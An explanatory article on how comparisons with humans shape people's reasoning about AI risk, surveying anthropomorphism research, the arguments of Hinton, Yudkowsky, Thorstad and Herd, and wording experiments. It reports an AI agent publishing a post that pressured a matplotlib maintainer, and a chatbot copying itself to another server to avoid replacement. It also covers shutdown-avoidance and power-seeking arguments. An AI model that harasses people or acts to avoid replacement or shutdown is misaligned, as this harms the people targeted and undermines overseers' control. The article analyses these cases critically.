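# How analogies to humans shape people's reasoning about AI risk

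## What it means to reason about AI by comparison with people

People often judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, what goals it has and how dangerous it is by comparing it with a person. Sometimes the comparison is explicit, as when someone argues that a machine will resist shutdown because humans resist death. At other times it is implied by a verb, such as "wants" or "lies", or by an unstated expectation. Psychologists studied this habit in people's dealings with gods, pets and computers long before chatbots became common. It matters for AI risk because language models, the programs behind chatbots, converse fluently, and because users, voters and regulators have to assess systems whose workings even the developers only partly understand. Researchers disagree about whether the comparison helps or misleads people.

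An incident from February 2026 shows how much two descriptions of the same behaviour can differ. An AI agent (a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out) submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

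PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* described the agent as if it were a person, saying that it "retaliated" and that its blog was "angry". This description naturally raises worries about grudges and about what an agent might do next to someone who crosses it. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026), from a group of internet-policy scholars, treated the agent's behavior as the output of software. It asked who had set up the account, what conditions they had put on its blog posts, and whether anyone had told it to react angrily. Its concern was liability, and it proposed renaming AI safety research "software liability research".

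The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by Shambaugh, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" and said that they gave it only five-to-ten-word replies ("respond how you want") and had not read the attack before it appeared. A configuration file in plain English told the agent that it was a programming god, that it should not stand down, and that it should not be an asshole. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. If the first explanation is right, both descriptions of the incident were partly correct. A human's configuration did matter, as the Internet Governance Project suspected, though the operator's account did not support its further suspicion of a staged laboratory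 experiment. Nobody ordered the attack, as the story of retaliation implied, but it does not follow that the agent felt wronged.

### The terms

Someone who draws an analogy between humans and an AI system reasons that humans have properties A and B, the system has A, and so the system probably has B too. The strength of this inference depends on why A and B occur together in humans, and on whether the same connection holds in the system. For example, people who write indignant essays are usually indignant, because the feeling moves them to write. A language model may produce such an essay because it has learned from many others, rather than because it feels indignant.

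Anthropomorphism is broader and need not involve any inference. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) define it as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the behaviour of nonhuman agents. The term doesn't imply a mistake, since somebody who says that a chess program plans ahead is anthropomorphising and may well be correct. Anthropomorphism also differs from human-like design because it happens in the observer, whereas a name, a voice or a face is a feature of the product. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* makes this distinction for robots.

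Mechanomorphism is the opposite habit, assuming that an AI system must behave like a simple machine or tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently, for attributing machine-like properties to things that are not machines. Mechanical wording can mislead too. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, some commentators wrote of AI "civilizations". Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, preferred "prompt loops" and explained the supposed swarm as one program dividing up its own work. He later added a correction, since OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops.

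A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts differently. The matplotlib coverage is not a clean example, because the two accounts differ in which facts they include as well as in their wording.

Mind perception is the extent to which people attribute a mind to something. Researchers commonly divide it into agency (thinking, planning, acting) and experience (feeling, sensing), although Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) note in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that other studies have found a single dimension or three. The division matters because people can attribute one without the other. For example, someone may believe that a navigation system plans routes without believing that it feels anything.

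### How a comparison gets into the reasoning

Comparisons with people shape reasoning about AI risk most visibly when someone states them as arguments. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports a London lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI researcher, described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when researchers said they would replace it. "They want to survive like we do," he concluded. Others can challenge an argument stated this openly, and the article does so by citing transcripts of a test in which researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that a person who goes to fetch a coffee does not start by accumulating all the world's resources. Her objection also relies on a human analogy, but uses it to argue the opposite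 side. When the magazine asked Hinton to defend his claim, he gave an argument that does not depend on a comparison with humans, so refuting the analogy would not refute it. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will see that it must survive to reach the goals it has.

Word choice can shape how people reason about AI without giving them an argument to dispute. Saying that an AI system "retaliated", for example, implies a motive without arguing that it had one. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that such language leads people to treat AI systems as independent decision-makers rather than as tools that people and institutions build and deploy. Grammar may also contribute. Freire and colleagues point to the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", in which the verb puts the program in the position of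 a speaker. They think this could strengthen anthropomorphism but doubt that it causes it on its own.

The third route is a tacit analogy, which shapes a conclusion without being stated. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, describes a mother who asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son's conversations with it had turned manic and delusional. The request makes sense if a chatbot, like a person, can look back on its conduct and find the reasons for it, but nobody had argued that it could. According to EPIC, ChatGPT replied with text resembling the language of error analysis. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) argues that perceptions of human-likeness usually arise unconsciously, and cites experiments in which people were polite to computers they knew to be machines. Tacit analogies are the hardest to prove,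 because a researcher has to infer them from the pattern of someone's conclusions, and a person can reach the same conclusion on other grounds.

### Why people make the comparison

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo developed the three-factor theory, the most widely cited psychological account of anthropomorphism, to explain why it varies so much. For example, the same person might talk to their car one day and not the next.

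Their first factor, elicited agent knowledge, is cognitive. People know more about humans, especially themselves, than about any other kind of agent, and they learn it earliest. They start from this knowledge when they encounter something unfamiliar, and they stay closer to it when the thing has a humanlike voice, gestures or shape. Akbulut and colleagues describe this as a skewed induction, in which people's conclusions about nonhumans are biased towards the most accessible evidence.

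The other two factors are motives, effectance and sociality. Effectance is the wish to understand, predict and deal competently with whatever affects us. Treating a thing as if it had intentions gives people a ready explanation of its behaviour and a way to predict it. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in five studies by varying how unpredictable a nonhuman agent seemed, and found that people anthropomorphised more when their need for mastery was greater. Sociality is the wish for company. In one experiment cited by Akbulut and colleagues, researchers made some participants more aware of their own loneliness, and those participants saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like.

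Conversational AI scores high on all of these factors. It uses language, it surprises people, and some of them talk to it because they are lonely. The effectance factor matters for judgements of risk because, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, anxiety about an uncertain agent and the perceived importance of predicting it both make anthropomorphism more likely. This suggests that people most readily compare a system to humans when it is unpredictable and has the power to affect them. Such systems are also the ones whose risks most need a sober estimate. The theory covers when people attribute human traits to a system, but not when they are right to do so or whether they then estimate its risks well.

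### Predicting a system from its design or from its goals

Attributing goals to a machine can be a sensible way to predict its behavior. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, argued this using the example of a chess computer, whose moves an opponent could try to predict in three ways. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to the state of the hardware. This is hopeless for predicting a chess move, though useful for noticing that the machine is unplugged. Taking the design stance means following the program's instructions and assuming that each part works as intended. Taking the intentional stance means crediting the computer with information and goals, then asking what the most rational move would be. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so a player's best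 hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human opponent.

He called the choice pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". He argued that whether the computer really has beliefs makes no difference to the calculation, and that the same person can take the intentional stance when competing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Later writers on language models sometimes call this a "useful fiction", as in two of the manuscripts covered by *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026).

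The stance justifies fewer assumptions than it may seem to. Dennett imagined explorers on a distant planet who predict its inhabitants' behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because the explorers assume only that the inhabitants are rational, perceive and act, not that they share peculiarly human hopes, foibles and pleasures. The explorers also need some independent way to work out what the inhabitants want. They can infer it from natural selection, because evolved creatures will mostly pursue what keeps them alive and reproducing. A language model has no such history, so anyone who ascribes goals to it has to infer them from its training, its instructions and its record of behaviour. If they infer the wrong goals, their predictions fail.

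The matplotlib agent illustrates the difference between taking the intentional stance and making a human analogy. Its operator had told it to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes and blog often. Its configuration file also contained an instruction not to stand down, which either the operator or the agent may have written, since the agent could edit the file. After a named maintainer closed its request, the agent published a post putting public pressure on him. Explaining the post by the agent's goals and its information about the closed request is taking the intentional stance. Saying that the agent was also humiliated is making a human analogy, which needs separate evidence.

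Language models attract this stance strongly. One reason, following Dennett, is that developers know how they trained a model but cannot trace its reply to a given prompt the way they could trace a line of code. Another is that for most of history, as *LLMorphism* (2026) observes, open-ended, meaningful language came overwhelmingly from human speakers. It is therefore plausible that people take fluent replies as a sign of a mind. In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell draws a comparison with Sora, a program that generates video. Nobody imagines Sora scheming to avoid shutdown until it finishes a clip, because it does not talk. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the effect, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and add that such an impression is not always false. With agents like the one in the matplotlib case, the two stances overlap. The configuration file is part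 of the design, but it describes a character, so anyone predicting from the design still has to ask what such a character would do.

### Capability, intention and danger

People judging AI risk may be estimating what a system can do, what it is trying to do, or how much harm it may cause, and comparing the system to a person can raise one of these estimates while lowering another. According to work that Akbulut and colleagues review, users see voice assistants that speak with human fluency as more intelligent and competent, and then hand them more tasks. Users rate the assistants as more capable but become, if anything, less wary of them. The effect also depends on which human trait a description mentions. In four vignette experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, randomly assigned groups read different versions of a short text and then answered the same questions. Describing an AI as autonomous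 raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did, while describing it as sentient raised mind perception and moral concern more.

An AI system can be dangerous without intending harm. Mitchell sees no will to survive in current systems, but she told Quanta Magazine that one with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm while "just role-playing". Shambaugh, the target of the attack, similarly argued that whether a few people steer swarms of agents or the agents rewrite their own goals is "a distinction with little difference" to the people they harm. Someone who learns that a system is only a program may drop a mistaken belief about its motives but also start to worry too little about what it can do.

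### When a changed judgement is a mistaken one

Suppose that one group reads a neutral account of the matplotlib agent and puts the chance of another attack within a month at 10%, while a second group reads the same facts described in terms of a grudge and puts it at 30%. (The numbers are invented.) Whether the human wording distorted the second group's judgement depends on how often agents with that kind of configuration attack again. If the rate is 5%, the wording moved readers away from the truth. If it is 40%, the wording moved them closer, and the neutral account left its readers complacent. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be correct, so a framing effect shows that at least one group is wrong, but not which one.

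That third number is easier to get for some judgements than for others. Testers can measure capability directly. Intention is harder to measure because people disagree about what counts as an intention, and there is no accepted test for experience. Freire and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence for each capacity that people attribute to a system, so a general verdict for or against anthropomorphism can't settle the matter.

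Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of the problem. Analysing an argument can show whether its conclusion depends on the human comparison, but not whether anyone believes the conclusion for that reason. In a vignette experiment, random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in answers to the description, though answers given a minute after reading it may not last the week. Explicit measures, such as asking people what swayed them, miss whatever they did not notice. Implicit measures, such as reaction times, may detect those influences, but a quick response is not yet a belief about risk. Surveys measure how common a belief is and what tends to accompany it, but not what causes it. A case report like Shambaugh's shows that something can happen but gives little indication of how often, and most readers encounter the case in someone else's wording. Only observing AI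 systems themselves can establish how often it happens, and a rate measured on one model under one set of instructions may not hold for the next.

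## Arguments about AI risk that rest on a human analogy

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI systems had acquired a will to survive and learned to lie. He had first said that four billion years of evolution show that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". Quanta Magazine, reporting the speech, suggested that this was a skewed view of evolution and asked whether a machine can want anything.

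Harari compared AI with evolved creatures in general, but the same form of argument is common with humans alone: humans have properties P and Q, the AI system has P, so it probably has Q too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) classes most arguments by analogy as inductive, meaning that the premises can support the conclusion more or less strongly but cannot guarantee it.

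An opponent can deny that the system has P, as a Quanta Magazine writer does when she doubts that machines want things, or accept that it has P but deny that Q follows.

### What links the two properties

Scientists have often argued by analogy, and a good number of these arguments failed. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* collects examples. Galileo saw shadows on the moon that had the shape and motion of mountain shadows on Earth, and he correctly inferred that the moon has mountains. He also saw depressions that looked like sea beds, but the moon has no seas. Physicists who knew that sound and water waves travel through a medium inferred that light must too, and looked for an "ether" that does not exist.

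The logician George Joyce wrote in 1936 that the value of an inference from analogy depends entirely on a causal connection between the property two things share and the further property being inferred. Norton answers that this requirement is not enough to exclude false inferences. Basins, water and seas are causally connected on Earth, but inferring from this that the moon's basins hold seas would still be a mistake.

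Later philosophers tried to turn this into a general test. In 1966, Mary Hesse distinguished the resemblances between two systems from the causal relations within each, and held that a known difference counts heavily against the argument if it tends to prevent Q. In 2010, Paul Bartha also allowed non-causal relations, such as a reliable correlation, but required the arguer to state the relation and to have no compelling reason to think it fails in the new case. Norton doubts that any template can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each analogy depends on some particular fact about the case. All these views lead to much the same practical advice for arguments about AI, which is to find out what connects P with Q in humans and then check whether the AI system has it too.

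A long list of similarities between an AI and a person is not enough to show that they share some further trait if none of those similarities produces the trait in people. A chatbot may share a person's vocabulary, manners and sense of humour, for example, but none of these makes people hungry, so they are no reason to think the chatbot gets hungry. Freire and colleagues apply the same caution to ability, noting that human-like performance does not have to come from a human-like mind.

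### A worked example: people seek power, so AI will

One argument is that intelligent people pursue power, so an intelligent AI system will too. Whether the argument works depends on why intelligent people seek power, and there are at least two quite different explanations.

One explanation for the human wish to dominate is that it evolved. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and rank, and those who wanted to come out on top left more descendants. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, speaking to Big Think, added that even among humans, intelligence does not always come with a wish to dominate. There is already a highly advanced form of intelligence that tends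 not to have that wish, he said, "and they're called women". The joke has a serious point, because a single class of intelligent beings without the drive is enough to show that intelligence alone does not produce it.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry suggests language makes the mistake easier. We use "goal" both for an animal's permanent drives, which come with a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, and for the narrow target a programmer gives a piece of software. Someone who starts with the second meaning can slip into the first without noticing.

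If the evolved drive fully explains the human behavior, the inference from humans to AI fails. AI systems could still behave similarly for other reasons. *The Selfish Machine* quotes LeCun's argument that AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection" and then questions the assumption behind it. For example, if companies and users keep the systems that are good at getting themselves kept, that is a kind of selection. A language model might also learn the behavior from its training text, which describes many ambitious people. Each of these would be a new argument that needs its own evidence, and LeCun's reply would not answer it.

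The other explanation is that people seek power because it is useful. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this applies to AI too, using two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things help with all of the final ones. Money, computing power and not being switched off would help an agent cure a disease or win at chess. Like the argument about subgoals that Hinton gave Quanta Magazine, this one doesn't mention humans. Ambitious people are a vivid example of it, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

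The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a mathematical version that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step the agent has to wait. The agent's power in a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

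V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent has power in this sense when it is well placed to get whatever it happens to want. Turner and colleagues prove that if we shuffle the rewards among the states, the states that keep more options open tend to have more power, and moving into them tends to be the best choice.

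For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room where it can settle in corner A or corner B. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and switching off has the highest value in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on, and this conclusion doesn't require assuming that it fears death.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. He separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

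Thorstad also objects to the counting. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which he calls Dreamland. In the toy case, if there are ten such states and still two corners in the room, a Dreamland state has the top value in ten twelfths of the orders, so by the same reasoning most agents will choose Dreamland. A defender of the argument can accept this, which gives designers an easy fix, or reply that a sensible agent would value all ten states about the same as it would a single off state. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it gives up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. An agent acts on the values it has, and reordering them tells us little about which values training will produce.

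Thorstad is fairly optimistic about those values, but his evidence is thinner here. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sound moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan described to it, but not how an agent would act when it has tools and a target and nobody is asking it questions. His main conclusion, which doesn't depend on this exchange, is that the arguments he reviews make some power-seeking plausible but don't prove that it would reach a catastrophic degree. This doesn't rule out catastrophic power-seeking.

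The bank robbery example is also a human analogy, this time on the sceptical side. People find power useful, but their scruples mostly stop them well short of committing crimes to get it. Anyone who uses people to estimate how far an AI system would go is assuming that the system has something like those scruples. The human case is then more than an illustration, so it needs the same check as before.

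### Yudkowsky and Soares against both comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about catastrophic risk from AI, thinks comparing AI to humans misleads people mostly when the comparison is unstated. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) attributes this to how people predict each other. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so they could predict it by imagining themselves in its place. The method still produces confident answers when the other mind is nothing like ours.

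His example is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive and never considered whether an insect would. If challenged, the artist might say that an advanced alien would re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change, so this reply also assumes a human preference. The hope that a clever enough AI would revise its goals until they were kind has the same structure.

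Yudkowsky claims that people apply human assumptions to nonhuman minds without noticing, and cites a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil in support. Participants said that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God rescuing people, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about "Uncomp", a supercomputer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistakes, though significantly fewer. Barrett and Keil tested how people remember and understand stories, and did not ask how dangerous Uncomp was. Their results support the idea that human assumptions persist even when they contradict people's stated beliefs, but don't show whether those assumptions raise or lower people's estimates of risk.

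Yudkowsky thinks analogies to humans often make people less worried about AI. People may expect a system to be friendly when they have only a vague idea of what would make it so, and he considers this mistaken belief more dangerous than not knowing how to build a friendly AI. They also underestimate what intelligence can do, because the word makes them compare Einstein with an average person instead of humans with other animals. Human intelligence produced guns, for example, even though a professor is no match for a man who has one.

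Eliezer Yudkowsky also criticizes alarming arguments about AI. In what he calls the giant cheesecake fallacy, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of them. It is the same mistake to conclude that an AI will wipe out humanity because it could, without explaining what would motivate it to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, but they reject some arguments for that conclusion in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One is that AI systems will resent years of unpaid work and take revenge, which assumes that they have human emotions. Another is that an AI will blindly carry on with a task like a runaway lawnmower, never realising that people would have objected. This is mechanomorphism,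 or treating the AI as a simple machine. They argue that a system good enough at prediction to be so dangerous would know exactly what people had meant, but they worry that it would not care.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of mechanomorphism is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989 he called the idea of a computer world champion ridiculous, because a machine would always lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 an early version of IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in a way that he found "wonderful and extremely human". He won that match and concluded that the machine's intelligence was inefficient and inflexible. He lost the next match in 1997. Yudkowsky and Soares think that he was picturing a human player without intuition or imagination, and expected the machine to play as badly as that person would. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions to find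 the moves that a human would find by intuition and imagination.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that humans occupy a tiny region of the range of possible minds, and that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. He says that this range "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". It does rule out inferring much about a system from the bare fact that it is intelligent. But developers don't choose minds at random from the whole range. They now train language models to predict human writing, which may make the models more like us in some respects than the size of the range suggests. Yudkowsky could hardly have had this kind of training in view when he drafted the chapter in 2006. The supplement's advice to look at how a system is made and how it behaves is compatible with finding such similarities.

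### Fear as a projection

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao argues that people who fear superintelligence are anthropomorphising, and doing it badly. He accepts that AI can do harm as other technologies do, through misdiagnosed X-rays or a faulty update to a fleet of cars. He objects to a special fear of AI, which he thinks people develop by attributing to machines enlarged versions of traits they see in themselves, such as intentions or self-awareness.

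As Rao reconstructs it, they begin with a vague human trait, "intelligence", and pick something measurable that goes with it, such as how many moves ahead a player can think. When that number rises, they conclude that intelligence has risen too. They then assume that other human traits are also rising, and combine them all into a single being with a will of its own. Rao's counterexample is a printed bus timetable, which sets out a thousand moves in advance but has no intelligence.

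Rao argues that the fear doesn't make sense unless there is something it is like to be the AI, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, meaning that it has experiences from its own point of view. Only then can anyone ask whether those experiences are greater than ours. Rao doesn't rule out experience in machines. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one by one with silicon and admits he can't say that its experience would stop. But he denies that GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, the best-known systems when he was writing, had experiences, because they had learned from a heap of internet text and images rather than from a world, as an infant does. He considers a robot with a location and a body to protect a better candidate, but thinks the chance of getting from there to a real alignment problem is about the same as the chance that ghosts exist.

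In a reply below the essay, a reader identifies the weak point by asking whether Rao believes that nobody will ever build robots that can plan, invent and recover from failure, that such robots would not want to crush humanity, or that they could not. Knowing whether the robots have experiences would not answer any of these questions. The agent in Turner's model has no inner life, yet it still tends to avoid being switched off. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer did so by publishing a post, which it could do without a body.

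Rao's criticism succeeds against anyone who imagines advanced AI as a human mind with its abilities increased. It also somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's view, which places amoebas, village idiots and Einstein on a single scale of intelligence, because a system's rising score in one game is little evidence of where it belongs on that scale.

### People without the prosocial instincts

Seth Herd, who works on the alignment of AI agents, accepts most of the warnings about comfort but still recommends comparing AI to humans. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Herd points out that humans have many of the properties that worry safety researchers. They understand their situation, pursue goals stubbornly, deceive each other and are hard to predict, and some are very dangerous. People already know this, even if they have never heard of instrumental convergence. Herd also thinks the comparison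 fits agents built on language models better than the older idea of a program that maximises a formula, because these models imitate people in many ways and will seem even more human as developers give them memory.

Herd argues that humans have innate mechanisms that create and maintain concern for others. He says these are weak or absent in the 5 to 10% of people he counts as sociopathic or psychopathic, and absent in every AI system so far. He therefore suggests telling the public that developers will probably build something more like a human, with goals and an ability to solve problems on its own, but without our prosocial instincts.

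In Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen calls AI sentience a category error but still finds the human comparison useful. He largely agrees with a commentator who wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people for the future better than avoiding anthropomorphism at all costs.

Herd's message follows Hesse's method by naming both a resemblance and a difference that matters, but his opponents can do the same. LeCun imagines a human without the survival instinct and arrives at a harmless assistant, while Herd imagines one without concern for others and arrives at a threat. The comparison with humans doesn't establish which of the two is missing, or whether a model that learned from human writing lacks either of them entirely. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to both arguments, because Kasparov was misled by picturing a machine as a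 human with one part missing.

Herd also predicts, with low confidence, that human-like agents would alarm the public into a more accurate view of the danger. One commenter expected the opposite because some users already love their chatbots. Herd replied that the overall effect is hard to predict.

### Who picks the comparison

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained in 2024 that people choose most analogies about AI risk for the image they create, and that audiences then mistake the image for an argument. Among the comparisons he criticized was one the researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed in an interview, that training an AI may be like raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming and well treated but may still tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asked why the comparison used a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He accepted the chimpanzee as an illustration that a friendly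 appearance can deceive, but thought it worthless as evidence that an AI's friendly appearance probably will. He wanted detailed arguments about the AI systems themselves, and said that anyone who uses analogies to estimate a probability should first gather all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way.

Barnett expected AI systems to enter society with human concepts, learned from human data. Companies would train them to be kind, and would select and inspect them. The systems would work alongside people and befriend hundreds of millions of them.

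His critics objected to this passage. One argued that it described children, or at least friends, and that it reassures only because we know that children who grow up among affectionate people usually turn out well. If the same systems were described as incomprehensible minds that learned from a great deal of text about manipulating humans, the critic argued, "everywhere" and "interacting with us constantly" would sound like a threat. The critic thought this implicit comparison was worse than an open analogy because a reader could mistake it for a technical forecast. Barnett replied that he had put the passage in a separate section and had meant it to be evocative, not to serve as an argument, and he added a paragraph to the post to make this clearer. That may settle what he intended, but it doesn't show that the comparison had no influence on his expectations.

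Other critics defended the use of analogies. They argued that if people have to apologise for every analogy they offer, they will use fewer of them, including the good ones. Stating an analogy openly also reveals its assumptions, so a listener can quickly find the point of disagreement. Some thought that nobody can reason about a new subject without analogies. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science give some support to this last point. People reason about electric current by thinking of flowing water, and Kepler and Maxwell relied on analogy in their scientific work. But the encyclopedia also lists persuasion as a use of analogy, and this was the use Barnett complained about.

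The most practical suggestion was to offer analogies in opposing pairs and explain which one fits better, and where. Barnett's own example of chimpanzees and golden retrievers shows how this could work. People raise both with care, but they have bred only the dogs for tameness over many generations. The pair therefore raises the question of whether training an AI resembles breeding, which changes an animal's dispositions, or only upbringing, which works on dispositions that are already there. The same question applies to the comparison with children, who begin their upbringing with many dispositions that their parents did not instill. Someone who had heard only the chimpanzee analogy might not have thought to ask this question, though the pair does not settle it.

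### Analogies in law and policy

Lawyers cannot easily give up analogies, because courts decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas counts 55 analogies for AI, from electricity to demons. Several compare AI to a person or a human role, and each draws policymakers' attention to different problems.

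| AI as | What policymakers then consider |
|---|---|
| A mind | Consciousness, sentience, psychology |
| A slave | Full human ownership and control, with no standing for the AI |
| A companion | Privacy, excessive trust, deception, human dignity |
| An adviser | Confidentiality, and loyalty to the user's interests |
| A judge | Due process and bias |
| Our child | Parental duties, and the example that humans set |

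Maas describes how such comparisons influence what engineers try to build, what scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame them, and how legislators and judges respond. In the early 1950s, for example, official Soviet ideology rejected the analogy between humans and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with, and worked on managing large systems. The United States, by contrast, later spent a billion dollars on "machines that think".

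In international law, scholars have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons lead to very different conclusions about whether and how an army may use them. In US law, Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court that treats a chatbot as a kind of search engine may extend that protection to the company behind it, while a court that treats the chatbot as the author of what it writes may hold the company liable for every false statement. Here the comparison with a human speaker makes the developer more accountable, whereas Brookings had warned that human-like terms let developers avoid responsibility.

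These cases show that people with something at stake argue over analogies, and that the choice of analogy would have large consequences. They are weaker evidence that an analogy changed anyone's mind. A lawyer defending a chatbot company will look for a comparison that helps the company, and a judge may decide on a result before choosing the comparison that justifies it. In 2023, the US Supreme Court decided two cases that could have shaped how Section 230 applies to algorithms, but it did not rule on that question.

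Rather than look for the one correct metaphor, Maas recommends asking what a given comparison leaves out, which others were available, and which rules and institutions each would make relevant. Avoiding metaphor would not remove the problem, since definitions can imply a comparison too. In one study he cites, AI researchers tended to define AI by what it does technically, while policymakers more often defined it by human-like performance. The study suggested that the policymakers' definitions might steer policy towards future threats.

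## Experiments that change only the wording

Lawyers and legislators argue over how to describe AI because they expect the description to matter. Several teams have tested this in randomised experiments, and most found that human-like wording made little or no difference to what readers believed after a single sitting.

### The case for replacing human-like wording

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that human-like wording oversells systems that are likely to under-deliver, leads people to trust and rely on them too much, and hides the people who build and run them. A phrase like "ChatGPT helps the students" presents the program as an agent and leaves out the company behind it. They trace the complaint to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to researchers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He thought the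 name assumed what they had to prove, and suggested they call the loop "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

Brookings applies the same reasoning to legislation. A law that says "AI makes a decision" blurs the line between a program producing an output and an official choosing to act on it. Brookings would reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and describe systems as "classifying", "scoring" or "ranking". A statute could name the contractor that runs a face-matching algorithm, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it has to meet, instead of saying "AI verifies identity".

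In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), Bender and Inie list alternative wordings for everyday use. They replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", and "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT". They describe chatbots as "good for" a task rather than "good at" it, because "good at" suggests a skill. For "AI agent" they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because its acronym is ugly, and they invite better ideas.

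Part of the case against human-like wording is about accuracy and doesn't depend on how readers react. If a program has no intentions, "it lied" is false even if nobody believes it. But the claims about overselling, misplaced trust and lost accountability are predictions about readers. They imply that such wording will make people think AI systems are more capable and will move blame from companies to machines.

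### Two versions of the same articles

The most direct test of these predictions dates from 2026. The researchers recruited US residents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and excluded anyone who had a computer science degree or had taken an AI course. The 815 people in the final sample took a survey, read seven or eight pages of articles about AI, and then took a second survey. The researchers also asked nine comprehension questions and filtered participants by their scores.

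Four of the five groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. For each technology, one group read a version that described it in human-like terms and another read a plainer version. The researchers adapted real articles, including a feature from MIT Technology Review and an OpenAI product announcement. To make a text plainer, they replaced verbs associated with humans or rewrote sentences to describe people using the system instead of the system acting by itself. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content".

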